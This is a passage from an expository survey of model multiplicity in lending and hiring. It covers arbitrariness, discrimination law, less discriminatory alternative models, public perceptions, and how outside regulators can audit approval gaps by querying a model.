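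Suppose the lender did choose without thinking. Whether it thereby wronged Ben is a moral question, and writers on the subject disagree.

The textbook chapter *When is automated decision making legitimate?* describes two ways a decision can be arbitrary. It can be inconsistent, so that two people with the same qualifications get different results depending on when they apply or who handles the case. It can also follow a rule that nothing justifies, however consistently someone applies it, as when a coach picks a track team by the colour of the runners' shoes. Inconsistency makes it hard for people to plan their lives, and a rule without reasons shows a lack of respect for the people it affects. When the stakes are high enough, decision makers owe those people a justification, and the chance to try another lender may do little to reduce that duty.

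A deployed classifier fits neither description neatly. It gives the same file the same answer every time, so Ben could get inconsistent answers only if the lender retrains the network between his applications. The lender also has a reason to use it, unlike the shoe colours, because it predicts repayment better than guessing. But the lender has no reason to prefer this network to another that predicts equally well. The duty to justify a decision procedure could extend to the choice between such networks, but the chapter's examples do not show that it does.

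Creel and Hellman (2021), in *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, argue that a single arbitrary decision usually wrongs nobody. They consider three things "arbitrary" might mean. It might mean unpredictable. An unpredictable decision wrongs applicants who have relied on an employer's announced criteria, but the wrong is then the broken commitment. It might mean made without rules, which is hardly the problem with an algorithm. Most plausibly, it means that the decision maker acts unreasonably by using a method that serves its own goals badly. A loan applicant who complained of this would be claiming that the lender owes it to him to pursue its own profits efficiently, and Creel and Hellman see no basis for such a duty.

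They give a similar answer to the demand to treat like cases alike. An algorithm meets this demand if it means applying a rule consistently. If it means giving equally creditworthy people the same result, the complaint is again that the lender's tool is worse than it could be. Refusing someone because of race is wrong because it is discrimination, and such a refusal need not be arbitrary.

This argument is stronger against Ben than against the runners. A lender that picks one of several equally accurate networks serves its goals as well as it knows how, so by this standard its choice isn't arbitrary. The argument is a weaker reply to the textbook chapter, which bases the duty on respect for the applicant rather than on the lender's interests.

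Arbitrary exclusion is more serious when many employers use the same tool. Creel and Hellman note that more than a third of the Fortune 100 companies used HireVue's screening software. If one employer's tool has a quirk that excludes a good candidate, she can apply elsewhere. If most employers use that tool, she may be unable to find work in the whole sector. Such exclusion needs a justification whatever its cause, and an arbitrary rule has none. The justification must be stronger when the tool is more widely used or when people lose more, so excluding people from jobs and loans requires a stronger one than excluding them from minor services.

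Separate tools can have the same effect if developers train them on the same data. Much of the data behind medical deep learning in the United States came from patients in California, Massachusetts and New York. Models that different companies train on such data may make the same mistakes.

Since the harm lies in many institutions making the same mistake, Creel and Hellman recommend spreading mistakes out by drawing a model at random from a group of good ones for each decision. Suppose 70% of the equally accurate models would refuse Ben and he applies to ten lenders. If all ten use a single model drawn at random, the chance that they all refuse him is 70%. If each draws its own, the chance is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%. Randomising does much less for someone whom 99% of the models would refuse, because ten independent draws would still leave that person without a loan about 90% of the time.

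The remedy thus helps people in proportion to how evenly the models split on their cases. An applicant gains almost nothing if the only model that disagrees with the others is a network built around her file. That seems the right result, whereas using the most favourable classifier would produce the opposite.

Black and colleagues disagree that arbitrariness matters only at scale. They note that American credit law restricts arbitrary lending whether or not a borrower has other lenders available. Congress passed the Fair Credit Reporting Act partly to protect consumers from arbitrary information in credit reports, and lenders must tell rejected applicants the main reasons for the decision. But Black and colleagues also acknowledge that these laws generally require an explanation of the decision. A lender has to justify its way of deciding only when someone alleges that it disadvantages a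 protected group. The legal scholar Pauline Kim goes further, arguing that nobody is entitled to have a lender or employer choose one particular model over an equally accurate one. Black and colleagues reply that, by the same reasoning, accuracy doesn't require anyone to be given a particular prediction. Their reply shows that the lender was free to choose another model, but not that it had a duty to Ben to do so.

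### Arbitrariness in Canadian discrimination law

A legal claim is more promising when some groups bear more of the arbitrariness than others. Ganesh, Daldaban and colleagues (2024), in *The Cost of Arbitrariness for Individuals*, work through such a claim under Canadian law. They imagine an employer in Ontario whose developers build two hiring models with the same performance and the same rate of success for each group. The models recommend the same majority candidates but different candidates from an ethnic minority. The employer knows this and picks one of the models, and a rejected minority candidate sues.

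Canadian courts use a test from the Supreme Court's 2012 decision in *Moore v. British Columbia*. The candidate must show that they have a characteristic the law protects, that they suffered an adverse impact, and that the characteristic was a factor in it. Ontario protects ethnic origin, so the candidate meets the first requirement. Adverse impact is difficult to show because the minority as a whole gets its share of jobs.

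Ganesh and colleagues argue that the impact is unpredictability. Majority candidates can learn from past results which jobs suit them and how to improve their chances, while minority candidates' results depend more on which model the employer happens to use. A minority candidate may spend two years gaining the experience that the model favoured, then find that an updated model favours a further degree. In an earlier case, the Supreme Court defined discrimination to include burdens that fall on one group and not on others, and Ganesh and colleagues argue that this unpredictability is such a burden.

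Their evidence for the causal link is an experiment with 2,779 job applications to Canadian companies. They trained small neural networks with different features, settings and random seeds and compared 20 models at a time. Predictions for women were less consistent than predictions for men. This shows a disparity in one data set, but it does not show that group membership causes the disparity. An employer could also dispute the measurement, because the earlier work on flip probabilities found that changing the tolerance can change which group has more flips.

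If the candidate establishes all three points, they have made a prima facie case of discrimination, though the employer can still try to justify the practice. Ganesh and colleagues had no real cases to draw on, so nobody knows whether a court would accept unpredictability as an adverse impact.

The claim depends on measuring how much arbitrariness men and women each face. Ambiguity can't show a difference between them in a fully flexible family, because everyone gets a different prediction from some equally accurate model, so ambiguity is the same for both groups. Self-consistency, which Ganesh and colleagues used, can show a difference because it measures how often models disagree.

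Ben has no claim under this analysis if the decision to refuse him had nothing to do with a protected characteristic. That remains true even if every employer in a sector uses the same model and rejects the same people. Ganesh and colleagues call that outcome deeply unfair but outside the reach of discrimination law. They suggest that competition law might help, for example by preventing one developer from being the sole owner of the training data.

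### What people think of it

In *Perceptions of the Fairness Impacts of Multiplicity in Machine Learning*, Meyer, Kim and colleagues (2025) surveyed 358 adults in the United States who might be subject to such decisions. Each respondent received one of eight scenarios, which ranged from tumour detection and tax audits to airline upgrades. Respondents first learned that two equally good models can make different mistakes, using an example with pictures of cats and dogs. They then rated an AI system on four statements, learned that a second system performed equally well but sometimes decided differently, and rated the first system again.

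Overall, the ratings did not change significantly (p = 0.703), but two groups of statements moved slightly in opposite directions. On a seven-point scale, agreement that the system would make good and fair decisions fell by 0.122 points per statement, while agreement that using it was appropriate and that the respondent would feel comfortable with it rose by 0.131. The difference between these changes is statistically significant, but the researchers had not predicted it. These respondents became slightly more doubtful about the results, whereas philosophers and computer scientists mostly object to the procedure.

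Respondents had much firmer views about what to do when the two systems disagree. Each made eight choices between pairs of options, some of which had a small drawback such as a longer wait. They chose a human expert in 79.5% of the comparisons that included one, but a random decision in only 27.9% of the comparisons that included that option. They also disliked ignoring the disagreement and using the original system, though usually less than they disliked a random decision. Training a more complex model was fairly popular.

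People's dislike of random decisions conflicts with the remedy that Creel and Hellman recommend. Meyer and colleagues note that it is also a little puzzling, because to someone who meets the system once, a random decision is as unpredictable as one from an arbitrarily chosen model. The preference for a human expert was stronger when the stakes were high, but following it would require a lender with an ambiguity of 50% to refer half its applications to staff.

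Before the researchers had mentioned any options, some respondents proposed the most-favourable rule, which gives the affected person the outcome they would want. When asked what should happen if the systems disagreed, people suggested this most often for tumour detection, tax audits and early access to a shopping app. In the paired choices, the rule did better when the system gave a benefit than when it imposed a penalty, the reverse of what Blackstone's ratio would suggest. The researchers left it out of scenarios where it was impossible, such as upgrades to a limited number of first-class seats.

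The survey measures whether people perceive unfairness, which doesn't settle whether anyone was wronged. Respondents also judged hypothetical systems, and nobody told them that their own result would have been different under the other model. Meyer and colleagues expect that people who learned this about themselves would rate the system less fair.

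## Rival models as evidence of discrimination

Ben has no clear legal claim just because an equally accurate model would have treated him differently, but a group of applicants may have one if an equally accurate model would have narrowed the gap between its approval rate and another group's. American lawyers use the term "less discriminatory alternative" for such a model, or for any other way of deciding that serves the same business purpose with a smaller gap.

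### The three steps of a disparate impact case

Under the American doctrine of disparate impact, a plaintiff can challenge a practice because of its effects, without showing that anyone meant to discriminate. Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, describe three steps. The plaintiff first shows that the practice selects one group less often than another. The defendant must then show that the practice meets a legitimate business need, such as a credit model predicting default reasonably well. If the defendant succeeds, the plaintiff can still win by showing that an alternative would meet the need equally well with a smaller disparity.

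Suppose the lender's 100 validation applicants are 50 men, 30 of whom repaid, and 50 women, 20 of whom repaid. The deployed model wrongly approves five men and wrongly refuses five women. An alternative model wrongly refuses five men and wrongly approves five women.

| | Men approved | Women approved | Gap | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deployed model | 35 of 50 | 15 of 50 | 40 points | 90% |
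| Alternative | 25 of 50 | 25 of 50 | 0 points | 90% |

The two models even have the same confusion table. The lender can justify using a model that is 90% accurate, but it cannot say that this accuracy requires a 40-point gap.

Congress wrote disparate impact into the employment statute in 1991, but federal agencies moved against it in credit and housing in 2026. The CFPB (2026), which regulates consumer lending, issued a final rule on the ground that the credit statute "does not authorize disparate-impact liability" (quoted in HousingWire). The rule took effect on 21 July, and Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* reports a second lawsuit against it. According to the housing coalition NLIHC, the housing department, HUD (2026), proposed in January to remove its own disparate impact regulations and leave the question to the courts; the Supreme Court had allowed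 such claims in 2015.

### A duty to search

Few rejected applicants could produce an alternative model, because plaintiffs usually have neither the data nor the expertise. Black, Koepke and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* that firms should have to look for an alternative before they deploy a model with a disparate impact. Developers already train and compare many candidates to find the most accurate, so they can also compare the candidates' approval gaps with little extra work.

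The legal argument is that a lender can hardly call its model necessary if it could have found an equally accurate one with a smaller gap through reasonable effort. Black and colleagues therefore propose that the defendant show, at the second step, that it made a reasonable search for one. The plaintiff could still present an overlooked alternative at the third step.

They find support in older cases. Soon after the Supreme Court recognised disparate impact in 1971, a federal appeals court held in *Robinson v. Lorillard* that an employer had to show that no acceptable alternative would serve its purpose with less racial impact. The Supreme Court described the separate third step in 1975, and courts and agencies have since disagreed about who has to prove what. The 1991 statute requires the plaintiff to show an alternative, but defines the concept by the law as it stood on 4 June 1989, the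 day before a Supreme Court decision that Congress wanted to undo. The law was already unclear at that point.

To meet the duty, a firm would need ways to collect or infer applicants' demographic data, measure the gap, search for alternatives and decide when to adopt one. It would also have to record why it stopped searching. Black and colleagues would expect more effort from a firm whose model has a larger gap, and would not accept money already spent on the old model as an excuse. They see no conflict between the duty and the Supreme Court's 2023 ruling against race-conscious college admissions, because a developer who compares models by their overall effects does not base any decision about an individual on race.

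Their main practical example is Upstart, a company that uses machine learning to assess borrowers. Upstart agreed to let an independent monitor examine its model, and the monitor found significantly lower approval rates for Black applicants than for non-Hispanic white applicants. The monitor then tried different subsets of the model's input features and different settings. It counted an alternative as equally good if its performance fell within the margin of uncertainty of Upstart's performance measure. Several alternatives met this standard and had smaller disparities. Upstart declined to adopt the monitor's approach, saying it would compromise accuracy too much.

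The dispute was about the tolerance that defines the equal-performance set. The monitor reasoned that Upstart had already accepted a model whose true performance might lie anywhere in the margin of error. But a noisier measurement has a wider margin, so this standard would require a firm that measures performance poorly to accept weaker alternatives. The process also took most of two years, and Upstart had changed its model before the monitor could recommend a replacement. Black and colleagues take this as a reason to make firms search for alternatives from the start.

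They also say that in many cases model multiplicity guarantees an equally accurate model with less disparate impact. The guarantee applies to the ways errors can be distributed among people, as in the table above, but training may not find a model that makes those errors. They acknowledge that the reduction may be small, particularly when the deployed model makes few errors, and that developers must test any reduction on new data. The evidence from actual searches is more persuasive than the guarantee. It includes the Upstart case and the finding by Dai and colleagues that deliberate search can find much fairer models.

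### A rule that passes both tests

If a plaintiff presents an alternative model, the court needs to know its accuracy and its approval gap. The lender's old records include outcomes, so they can show accuracy. Records of people who applied after deployment show the gap among the applicants the deployed model affected. But they are little help in measuring accuracy, since loans take years to run and nobody learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid. An obvious test is therefore to measure accuracy on the old records and the gap on the new ones.

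Laufer and colleagues prove that an absurd rule can pass this test. If no two applicants have identical files, some rule has perfect accuracy on one data set and zero disparity on another. To construct it, take the 100 old borrowers and suppose that 120 men and 80 women have applied since. The rule is a list of decisions:

- Approve each old borrower who repaid, and refuse each one who defaulted.
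- Among the new applicants, approve 60 men and 40 women drawn by lot, and refuse the others.
- Refuse anyone whose file is not on the list.

The model classifies every old record correctly and approves exactly half of each group of new applicants. Laufer and colleagues use a simpler version that approves every new applicant. The condition about identical files matters because a new applicant with the same file as an old borrower would have to get the same decision.

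No reasonable court would accept this list as an alternative, but it is hard to say exactly what disqualifies it. Memorising the data can't be enough to disqualify it, because a standard k = 1 classifier also gets all its training records right (each record is its own nearest neighbour), and a sufficiently expressive neural network can fit its training data perfectly. Either model can even reproduce the list. A k = 1 classifier does so if it stores all 300 files with the list's decisions as labels.

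Laufer and colleagues conclude that no sharp line separates the absurd rule from models trained on data in the ordinary way. Any definition of a less discriminatory alternative that relies only on measured performance will therefore admit rules like the list. Some established methods of fair learning also adjust a model to reduce its gap on the available data, so we can't draw a sharp line by pointing out that the list's approvals were chosen to close the gap, while ordinary training uses real outcomes.

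### Projected performance

Laufer and colleagues propose judging a model by how it would treat future applicants. A candidate counts as a less discriminatory alternative if it is "reasonably projected" to be at least as accurate as the deployed model and to have a significantly smaller gap in selection rates. Developers normally make such projections with held-out data, but a court may have none, because the plaintiff could have fitted the alternative to all the data in the case. The court then has to use judgement, and Laufer and colleagues make complexity an important part of it. Simple models tend to do better on new data than complex ones with similar scores on old data, so a court should be more suspicious of a complex candidate.

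They consider it reasonable to compare two models of the same class, such as two decision trees with at most five levels, by their measured performance on representative data. This works well if the class is rigid or both models come from the same training procedure, but less well for a broad class of neural networks. The lender could add a few units to its trained network for each person on the list. The resulting network might belong to the same class as the original and score better on every measure, so the difference between the two lies in how they were made.

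Comparisons between different classes of model remain largely unsettled. If a plaintiff's neural network outperforms the lender's logistic regression, it may have found a real pattern or it may have overfitted. Laufer and colleagues say that such comparisons cannot be conclusive in general and depend on the case, including the amount and complexity of the data. Model complexity is also an uncertain guide, since they note recent evidence that very large models can generalise well. Their definition correctly identifies what the court has to decide, but it is of little help when the plaintiff uses a different type of model, which may be unavoidable without access to the firm's methods. New data would help more, and the lender could provide it by testing the plaintiff's model on records it had kept private, much as in the contest that Sokol and colleagues imagine between lenders and refused applicants.

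The choice of data also affects who is to blame. Suppose the lender chose arbitrarily between two models that looked equally accurate and fair before deployment, and data on later applicants then suggest that the other model has a smaller disparity. If the court uses those data, the plaintiff can present that model as an alternative, although the lender had no way to tell the two apart when it chose. Laufer and colleagues treat this as a form of D-hacking, a term that Emily Black, Talia Gillis and Zara Hall introduced for choosing models by their measured fairness on known data. A firm can also D-hack by reporting a reduction in disparity that will not last.

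Chance alone can produce a large apparent improvement. Suppose 100 models would all have the same gap in the long run. On a list of 100 men and 100 women, any two models disagree about ten men and ten women, and which model approves each of these people is random. The measured gaps then have a standard deviation of about three percentage points. The smallest gap is typically about eight points below the average, so someone who presents only the model with that gap appears to have found a much fairer one.

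Laufer and colleagues recommend using only the data available before deployment to decide whether the firm did something wrong. All the data are relevant to deciding which model it should use from now on. A court that wants to do both with one definition has to choose, and Laufer and colleagues do not resolve that conflict.

### How small the gap can be

Laufer and colleagues show that a lender can use different repayment rates among men and women in its data to argue that no alternative can exist, but only if its model is very accurate. A perfectly accurate model would approve 30 of the 50 men and 20 of the 50 women, a gap of 20 percentage points.

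Changing the perfect model to refuse a man who would repay, or approve a woman who would default, narrows the gap by two points, so ten such errors close it. Any model that is 90% accurate or less on this list therefore has an alternative that is at least as accurate and has no gap. A model that is 95% accurate makes only five errors, so the smallest gap it can have is ten points.

The general theorem measures a model's usefulness by U = TPR − λ · FPR, where TPR is the share of repayers approved, FPR is the share of defaulters approved, and λ is the weight of a wrong approval. Let n₁ and n₂ be the sizes of the two groups, n₊ and n₋ the numbers of repayers and defaulters, and b₁ and b₂ the groups' repayment rates, with b₁ the higher. A zero-gap alternative that is at least as useful exists if and only if the deployed model's U is no higher than

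U* = 1 − min( n₁/n₊ , λ · n₂/n₋ ) · (b₁ − b₂).

In the example, λ is 1 and all four numbers are 50, so U* = 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, which corresponds to 90% accuracy. The theorem allows rules that decide some cases at random, to avoid fractions of a person. On the Adult and German Credit data, ordinary models were well below the level at which the limit matters.

This refutes the claim that an alternative is impossible, but it doesn't supply one that a lender could use. The model in the proof approves people based on their outcomes, so the proof allows the same complete freedom as the family that can fit any labels. Laufer and colleagues warn against reading the result as proof that such models are always available or easy to find.

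Finding the least discriminatory rule can also be hard, even for a lender that knows every applicant's true chance of repaying. Suppose files fall into categories, and everyone in a category gets the same decision. Each approved category then adds a fixed positive or negative amount to the gap and a fixed amount to usefulness. Finding categories whose contributions to the gap cancel is like finding whole numbers, some positive and some negative, that add up to zero. The number problem is NP-complete, which means nobody knows a method that solves every large case quickly. Laufer and colleagues turn any list of numbers into a population of applicants for whom a less discriminatory rule exists only if some of the numbers add up to zero, so the search for such a rule is NP-complete too.

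The result is weaker when an approximate answer is enough. If the law ignores reductions smaller than some minor amount, a lender with full information can efficiently find a rule close enough to the best one that nobody could present a significant improvement. The hard cases also need categories with enormous numbers of people. For 50 men and 50 women, a computer can use a 51 × 51 table to record the most useful rule for each combination of the number of men and the number of women approved, updating the table once for each category. Real lenders have difficulty because they do not know anyone's true chance of repaying and have to estimate it from a sample.

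### Searching 100 retrained models

Laufer and colleagues also tried a simple search that a firm could run with ordinary tools. They split the Adult data into training, selection and test sets. They trained 10,000 random forests, each on a random resample of the training set, and drew up to 100 at a time. From each draw they picked the model with the smallest gap on the selection set and tested it on the test set. They repeated the draw 2,000 times, and did the same with other types of model and with new random seeds. The table compares the chosen model with the average model in draws of 100.

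| Model and search method | Change in gap | Change in usefulness (U) | How often the choice also had the smallest gap in testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest, resampled data | −1.0 points | +0.012 | 37% |
| Random forest, new seeds | −0.6 points | +0.013 | 30% |
| Decision tree, resampled data | −4.5 points | −0.011 | 73% |
| Logistic regression, resampled data | −1.7 points | −0.019 | 64% |

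All four reductions in the gap were statistically significant on data not used to choose the models. With random forests, the chosen models were also slightly more useful, so a firm could have reduced the gap without losing usefulness. But the improvement was small, and logistic regression lost some usefulness. On the much smaller German Credit data, where the original gap was already narrow, the search did not significantly reduce the gap. It picked the model with the smallest gap in testing only about 1% of the time, no better than picking one of the 100 at random.

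These results support a duty to search, but they also affect how a court should treat the models a firm rejects. Even the resampled random forests on Adult included a fairer model than the chosen one in 63% of searches. A firm that searched in good faith would often have rejected a model that later proved less discriminatory. Laufer and colleagues therefore advise against punishing firms merely for considering and rejecting such models. Black and colleagues suggest that a rejected alternative can be evidence against a firm. The two positions are compatible if the court considers what the firm could have known when it chose.

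### Claimants with little data or access

Retraining 100 random forests takes little compute, but a plaintiff could not do the same with a large model that scores video interviews. The firm may also refuse to share its model and training data because they are trade secrets. *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (Cen, Karthik and colleagues, 2025) proposes estimating whether an alternative exists without building one of comparable size.

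Cen and colleagues consider the lowest loss that models of a given size can reach at each level of disparity. Loss here is cross-entropy, which penalises a model for giving a low probability to the actual outcome, and disparity is the difference in selection rates. If the contested model's loss is well above the lowest possible loss for its disparity, it has room for improvement. They derive a formula for an upper bound on that lowest loss in terms of the model's size and the amount of training data. The claimant trains as few as seven small models, fits the formula's constants to their results, and calculates the bound for a model as large as the contested one.

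The claimant needs test data, a small sample of the training data, and estimates of the contested model's size and the amount of data used to train it. The firm would have to provide everything except the test data, but it could keep the model secret. The formula depends on assumptions about how the data arise and the symmetry of the best models. It still worked in simulations that broke those assumptions. However, all the tests used synthetic data, so its accuracy for a real hiring or lending model is unknown.

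Even an accurate estimate may not be enough legally. According to Black and colleagues, courts do not accept a hypothetical or speculative alternative, and plaintiffs need evidence that their alternative would reduce the disparity. A bound calculated from seven small models is evidence that a better model exists, but it doesn't identify that model. The bound might be more useful for showing that a firm should have searched harder.

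### Testing when outcomes are missing

The plaintiff also has to establish accuracy without knowing whether refused applicants would have repaid. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026) develop a statistical approach to this problem in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*. They count a rule as an alternative if it is at least as accurate for each group, its gap is no larger, and it improves on at least one of these measures. They compare the deployed model with every possible rule based on the recorded features, but judge those rules on the whole population from which the applicants come, so a list that merely fits the sample has no advantage.

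One version of their method makes no assumption about why outcomes are missing. It fills in each missing outcome with whatever would make the deployed model right. If the model refuses Ben and nobody knows whether he would have repaid, the method assumes he would have defaulted. Liu and colleagues prove that this is the hardest case for any rival model. A rival that is more accurate for both groups in this case, without a larger gap, is more accurate for both groups whatever the missing outcomes would have been. They also show how to construct such a rival when one exists.

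This is a demanding standard, so a plaintiff who meets it has strong evidence that the deployed model could be better. The method also needs records of both repayments and defaults among people with every kind of file. A lender that has always refused everyone below a fixed income has no such records for those applicants.

The other version assumes that, among people with the same recorded features, the chance of observing an outcome does not depend on the outcome. The method can then give more weight to observed outcomes for the kinds of applicants whose outcomes are rarely observed. If the lender observes outcomes for only a quarter of the people with files like Ben's, each of those outcomes counts four times. Liu and colleagues use such weights to test the hypothesis that no alternative exists, while allowing for sampling error. The assumption fails if loan officers used unrecorded information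 from interviews that helps predict repayment.

The October 2026 draft is preliminary. It does not yet include software, applications to real data, or a finished procedure for testing the first version on a finite sample. A positive result would need to be interpreted carefully as evidence of discrimination, because the definition also covers a rule that is more accurate for both groups but leaves the gap unchanged. The plaintiff would still have to show that the lender could have narrowed the gap.

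## What an outside auditor learns from knowing the model family

An approval gap depends only on who gets a loan, so an auditor can measure it without repayment records. Suppose a regulator has the files of 10,000 past applicants, 5,000 men and 5,000 women, and may query the lender's system for its decision on any of them. The regulator cannot inspect the model, but the lender has disclosed its model family. In *Active Fairness Auditing*, Yan and Zhang (2022) study how much knowing the family helps.

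They separate two goals the regulator may have. One is to estimate the gap of the model that answered its queries. The other is to guarantee that the estimate will still hold if the lender switches to another member of the family that gives the same answers to those queries. Lenders retrain their models routinely, so the guarantee is useful even when everyone acts in good faith.

### When a few answers settle the rest

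Suppose the family consists of income cut-offs. If the lender approves an applicant who earns $60,000, it must also approve everyone who earns more. The regulator can query the person in the middle of the income list, then the person in the middle of the half that still contains the cut-off, and so on. If all incomes differ, 14 queries are enough to find the cut-off. The regulator then knows all 10,000 decisions, and the lender cannot change any of them without contradicting one of its 14 answers or using a model outside the family.

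Let H be the family, h the lender's model and S the set of people queried. The consistent set, or version space, contains every member of the family that gives the same answers:

H(h, S) = { g in H : g(x) = h(x) for every x in S }.

The approval gap μ(g) is the share of men that model g approves minus the share of women it approves. The diameter of the consistent set is its largest μ minus its smallest. Since μ lies between −1 and 1, the diameter is at most 2. If the regulator reports the midpoint between the largest and smallest μ, its error is at most half the diameter, whichever consistent model the lender uses.

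The diameter can shrink to almost nothing long before the regulator knows the model. Suppose men's incomes are spread evenly from $20,000 to $120,000 and women's from $0 to $100,000. The regulator asks about two people, and the lender refuses the one who earns $20,000 and approves the one who earns $100,000. The cut-off could still be anywhere between those incomes, but every cut-off in that range produces a gap of 20 percentage points. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (Ajarra and Basu, 2026) presents a method based on comparisons between members of different groups. In the paper's tests, the method estimated the gap accurately while several different models still fitted the answers.

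For any finite family, Yan and Zhang define the cost of an audit as the number of queries it needs in the worst case. If V is the current consistent set and ε the permitted error, then

Cost(V) = 0 if the diameter of V is at most 2ε, and otherwise
Cost(V) = 1 + min over x of max over y of Cost(V after answer y about person x).

The regulator asks about the person for whom the less helpful answer would leave the fewest further queries. No deterministic strategy needs fewer queries in the worst case. However, even approximating the number of queries needed is computationally intractable in general, so Yan and Zhang also give a practical algorithm. It repeatedly finds the models with the largest and smallest gaps among those consistent with the answers so far, and chooses queries that would rule out at least one of the two.

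### When every answer stands alone

These savings disappear if the family can fit any labels. Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024), in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, prove that the diameter is then

2 − (share of men queried + share of women queried).

Querying 10% of each group leaves a diameter of 1.8 out of a possible 2. To see why, suppose the lender approves 300 of the 500 men queried and 250 of the 500 women.

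| | Men approved | Women approved | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| People queried | 300 of 500 | 250 of 500 | 10 points |
| Consistent model with the largest gap | 4,800 of 5,000 | 250 of 5,000 | 91 points |
| Consistent model with the smallest gap | 300 of 5,000 | 4,750 of 5,000 | −89 points |

The proof splits each group's approval rate into a part from the people queried and a part from everyone else. The queried part is the same for every consistent model, so it cancels when we subtract one model's gap from another's. The unqueried men can add anything from 0 to 0.9 to the men's approval rate, and the unqueried women can add the same to the women's. A fully flexible family contains the models at both extremes, so the gap can vary by 0.9 + 0.9 = 1.8, whatever the answers were.

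The diameter depends only on the share of each group queried. An auditor who picks borderline applicants, or chooses each query based on earlier answers, therefore gets the same diameter as one who queries the same number of men and women at random. The split between the groups does matter. With 9,000 men and 1,000 women, querying 10% of each leaves a diameter of 1.8, while using all 1,000 queries on the women leaves a diameter of 1, but an auditor sampling at random can use either split too. The theorem also covers a regulator who knows nothing about the lender's model family, since the regulator would have to allow for every possible labelling.

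### Families that fit some labels but not all

Godinot and colleagues use a lookup table to study an intermediate case. This family contains every rule that approves at most m listed people and refuses everyone else. Suppose m is 1,000, and 500 queries in each group find 300 approvals in total. At most 700 approvals remain, and they could all go to men or all to women, so the diameter is 700/5,000 + 700/5,000 = 0.28. Each further approval found reduces the diameter, so well-chosen queries help. If the list has room for 4,500 more approvals, the diameter returns to 1.8. In a simulation with 1,000 people and 100 queries, the best possible queries did no better than random ones once the table could hold more than 70% of the people.

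They also offer a corollary for models that fit their training data perfectly but still predict well on new cases, a phenomenon known as benign overfitting. It assumes that the family can match any answers about the people queried while predicting everyone else's sex, or the reverse of it, with error rate ε. As printed, it puts the diameter at no less than

qₘ + q_w − 2q − 2ε(1 − q),

where qₘ, q_w and q are the shares queried among men, women and all applicants. If the regulator queries both groups at the same rate, the first three terms cancel and the bound is zero or negative. Since a diameter is never negative, the printed corollary establishes nothing in that case.

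The weakness comes from a step in the proof that replaces the sum of two group rates with their average, weighted by group size. If we keep the sum, the same assumptions give a stronger bound:

diameter ≥ 2 − qₘ − q_w − 2ε(1 − q)/p,

where p is the smaller group's share of all applicants. With two equal groups, 10% queried and ε at 5%, the diameter is at least 1.62. It cannot exceed 1.8 for any family, so clever queries could improve on random ones by at most 0.18.

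This supports much of what Godinot and colleagues wanted to show, but not their broader conclusion that nobody can audit large production models more efficiently than by random sampling. The result also depends on being able to infer people's sex from the files. If the files contain almost no information about it, ε approaches 50% and even the stronger bound falls to zero.

### Measuring the flexibility of real families

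To compare real families, Godinot and colleagues use a measure called Rademacher complexity. Label each of m people +1 or −1 by tossing a coin, and find the member of the family that matches these labels best. If σᵢ is person i's label and g(xᵢ) the model's prediction, also +1 or −1, the complexity is

R = average over coin tosses of [ max over g of (1/m) · Σ σᵢ g(xᵢ) ].

A model family that can match any labels scores 1, and one that never matches more than about half of them scores close to 0. Researchers can estimate this score on a real data set, which is difficult to do for the VC dimension.

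Godinot and colleagues tested linear models, perceptrons (early, single-layer neural networks), decision trees and gradient-boosted trees. They tried 500 combinations of settings in all and treated each as a separate family. They queried a random 10% of each data set, searched for the consistent models with the largest and smallest gaps, and averaged the diameter over 15 such samples.

| Data set | People | Highest complexity | Largest diameters | Diameters of well-tuned families |
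|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student Performance | 395 | 1 | close to the maximum | mixed |
| COMPAS | 6,172 | about 0.2 | well below the maximum | close to 0 |
| Adult Income | 22,268 | 1 | close to the maximum | close to 0 |

The diameter rose with model complexity on all three data sets. On the two larger ones, the gap could vary only a little for linear models and perceptrons, whatever their settings. The smallest had only 395 students, so even these simple models could fit many labellings and were harder to audit.

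The results for well-tuned families are encouraging, because a developer who wants accuracy on new cases would choose those families. But within most types of model, the settings that were hardest to audit lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point, so accuracy alone doesn't guarantee that a developer will avoid them. A regulator therefore needs to know the settings as well as the type of model. Gradient-boosted trees, for example, include both families that are easy to audit and families that are nearly impossible to audit with a guarantee.

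The small diameters are less certain than the large ones because the search may have missed more extreme models. The experiments also left out deep networks.

### What random sampling can still establish

The regulator can still estimate the gap of a model that stays fixed. The sample of 500 men and 500 women showed a gap of 10 points, with a 95% margin of error of about 6 points. That estimate is equally good whether the model is an income cut-off or a neural network that can fit any labels. The range from −89 to 91 points covers the gaps of other models that would have given the same answers.

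Yan and Zhang give an example in which the two goals need very different numbers of queries. Suppose every model in the family refuses all women, but its members can label the men in any way. About a dozen randomly chosen men are enough to estimate the gap to within 25 percentage points with 90% confidence, whether there are a hundred men or a million. To guarantee the same margin for every model consistent with the answers, the regulator may have to query half of the men. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (2026) also treats the model as fixed, and develops a test that queries people one at a time until the evidence is strong enough.

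Knowing the model family sometimes reduces the number of queries an auditor needs for an estimate. For linear classifiers whose features follow known normal distributions, Yan and Zhang show that the number grows roughly with the number of features or with 1/ε², whichever is smaller. Random sampling always needs a number that grows with 1/ε². For any family with a VC dimension of at least 1,600, they also prove that some population and model require a number of queries that grows roughly with the VC dimension or with 1/ε², whichever is smaller. When the VC dimension is very large, random sampling is therefore close to the best method in the worst case.

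Real audits can be much easier than the worst case. In *Audit Me If You Can*, Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues (2026) audited language models by training small stand-in models to reproduce their scores. They kept two stand-ins that fitted the scores collected so far, one implying the largest disparity and the other the smallest, then queried the audited model on the texts where the two disagreed most. They measured disparity as the difference between two groups in how well the model ranked positive cases above negative ones, on a scale from 0 to 1. For a hate-speech detector they had deliberately biased, the method needed 144 queries to bring the average error within 0.02, compared with 5,956 for random sampling balanced across groups. For GPT-4.1-mini, which predicted occupations from biographies, it needed 340 instead of 1,748.

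The advantage for the occupation task was small and uncertain when an error of 0.05 was acceptable. The audited models also stayed fixed throughout. The stand-ins were a different type of model from GPT-4.1-mini, so the range between them gives no guarantee about a model that replaces it.

### How far the gap could widen

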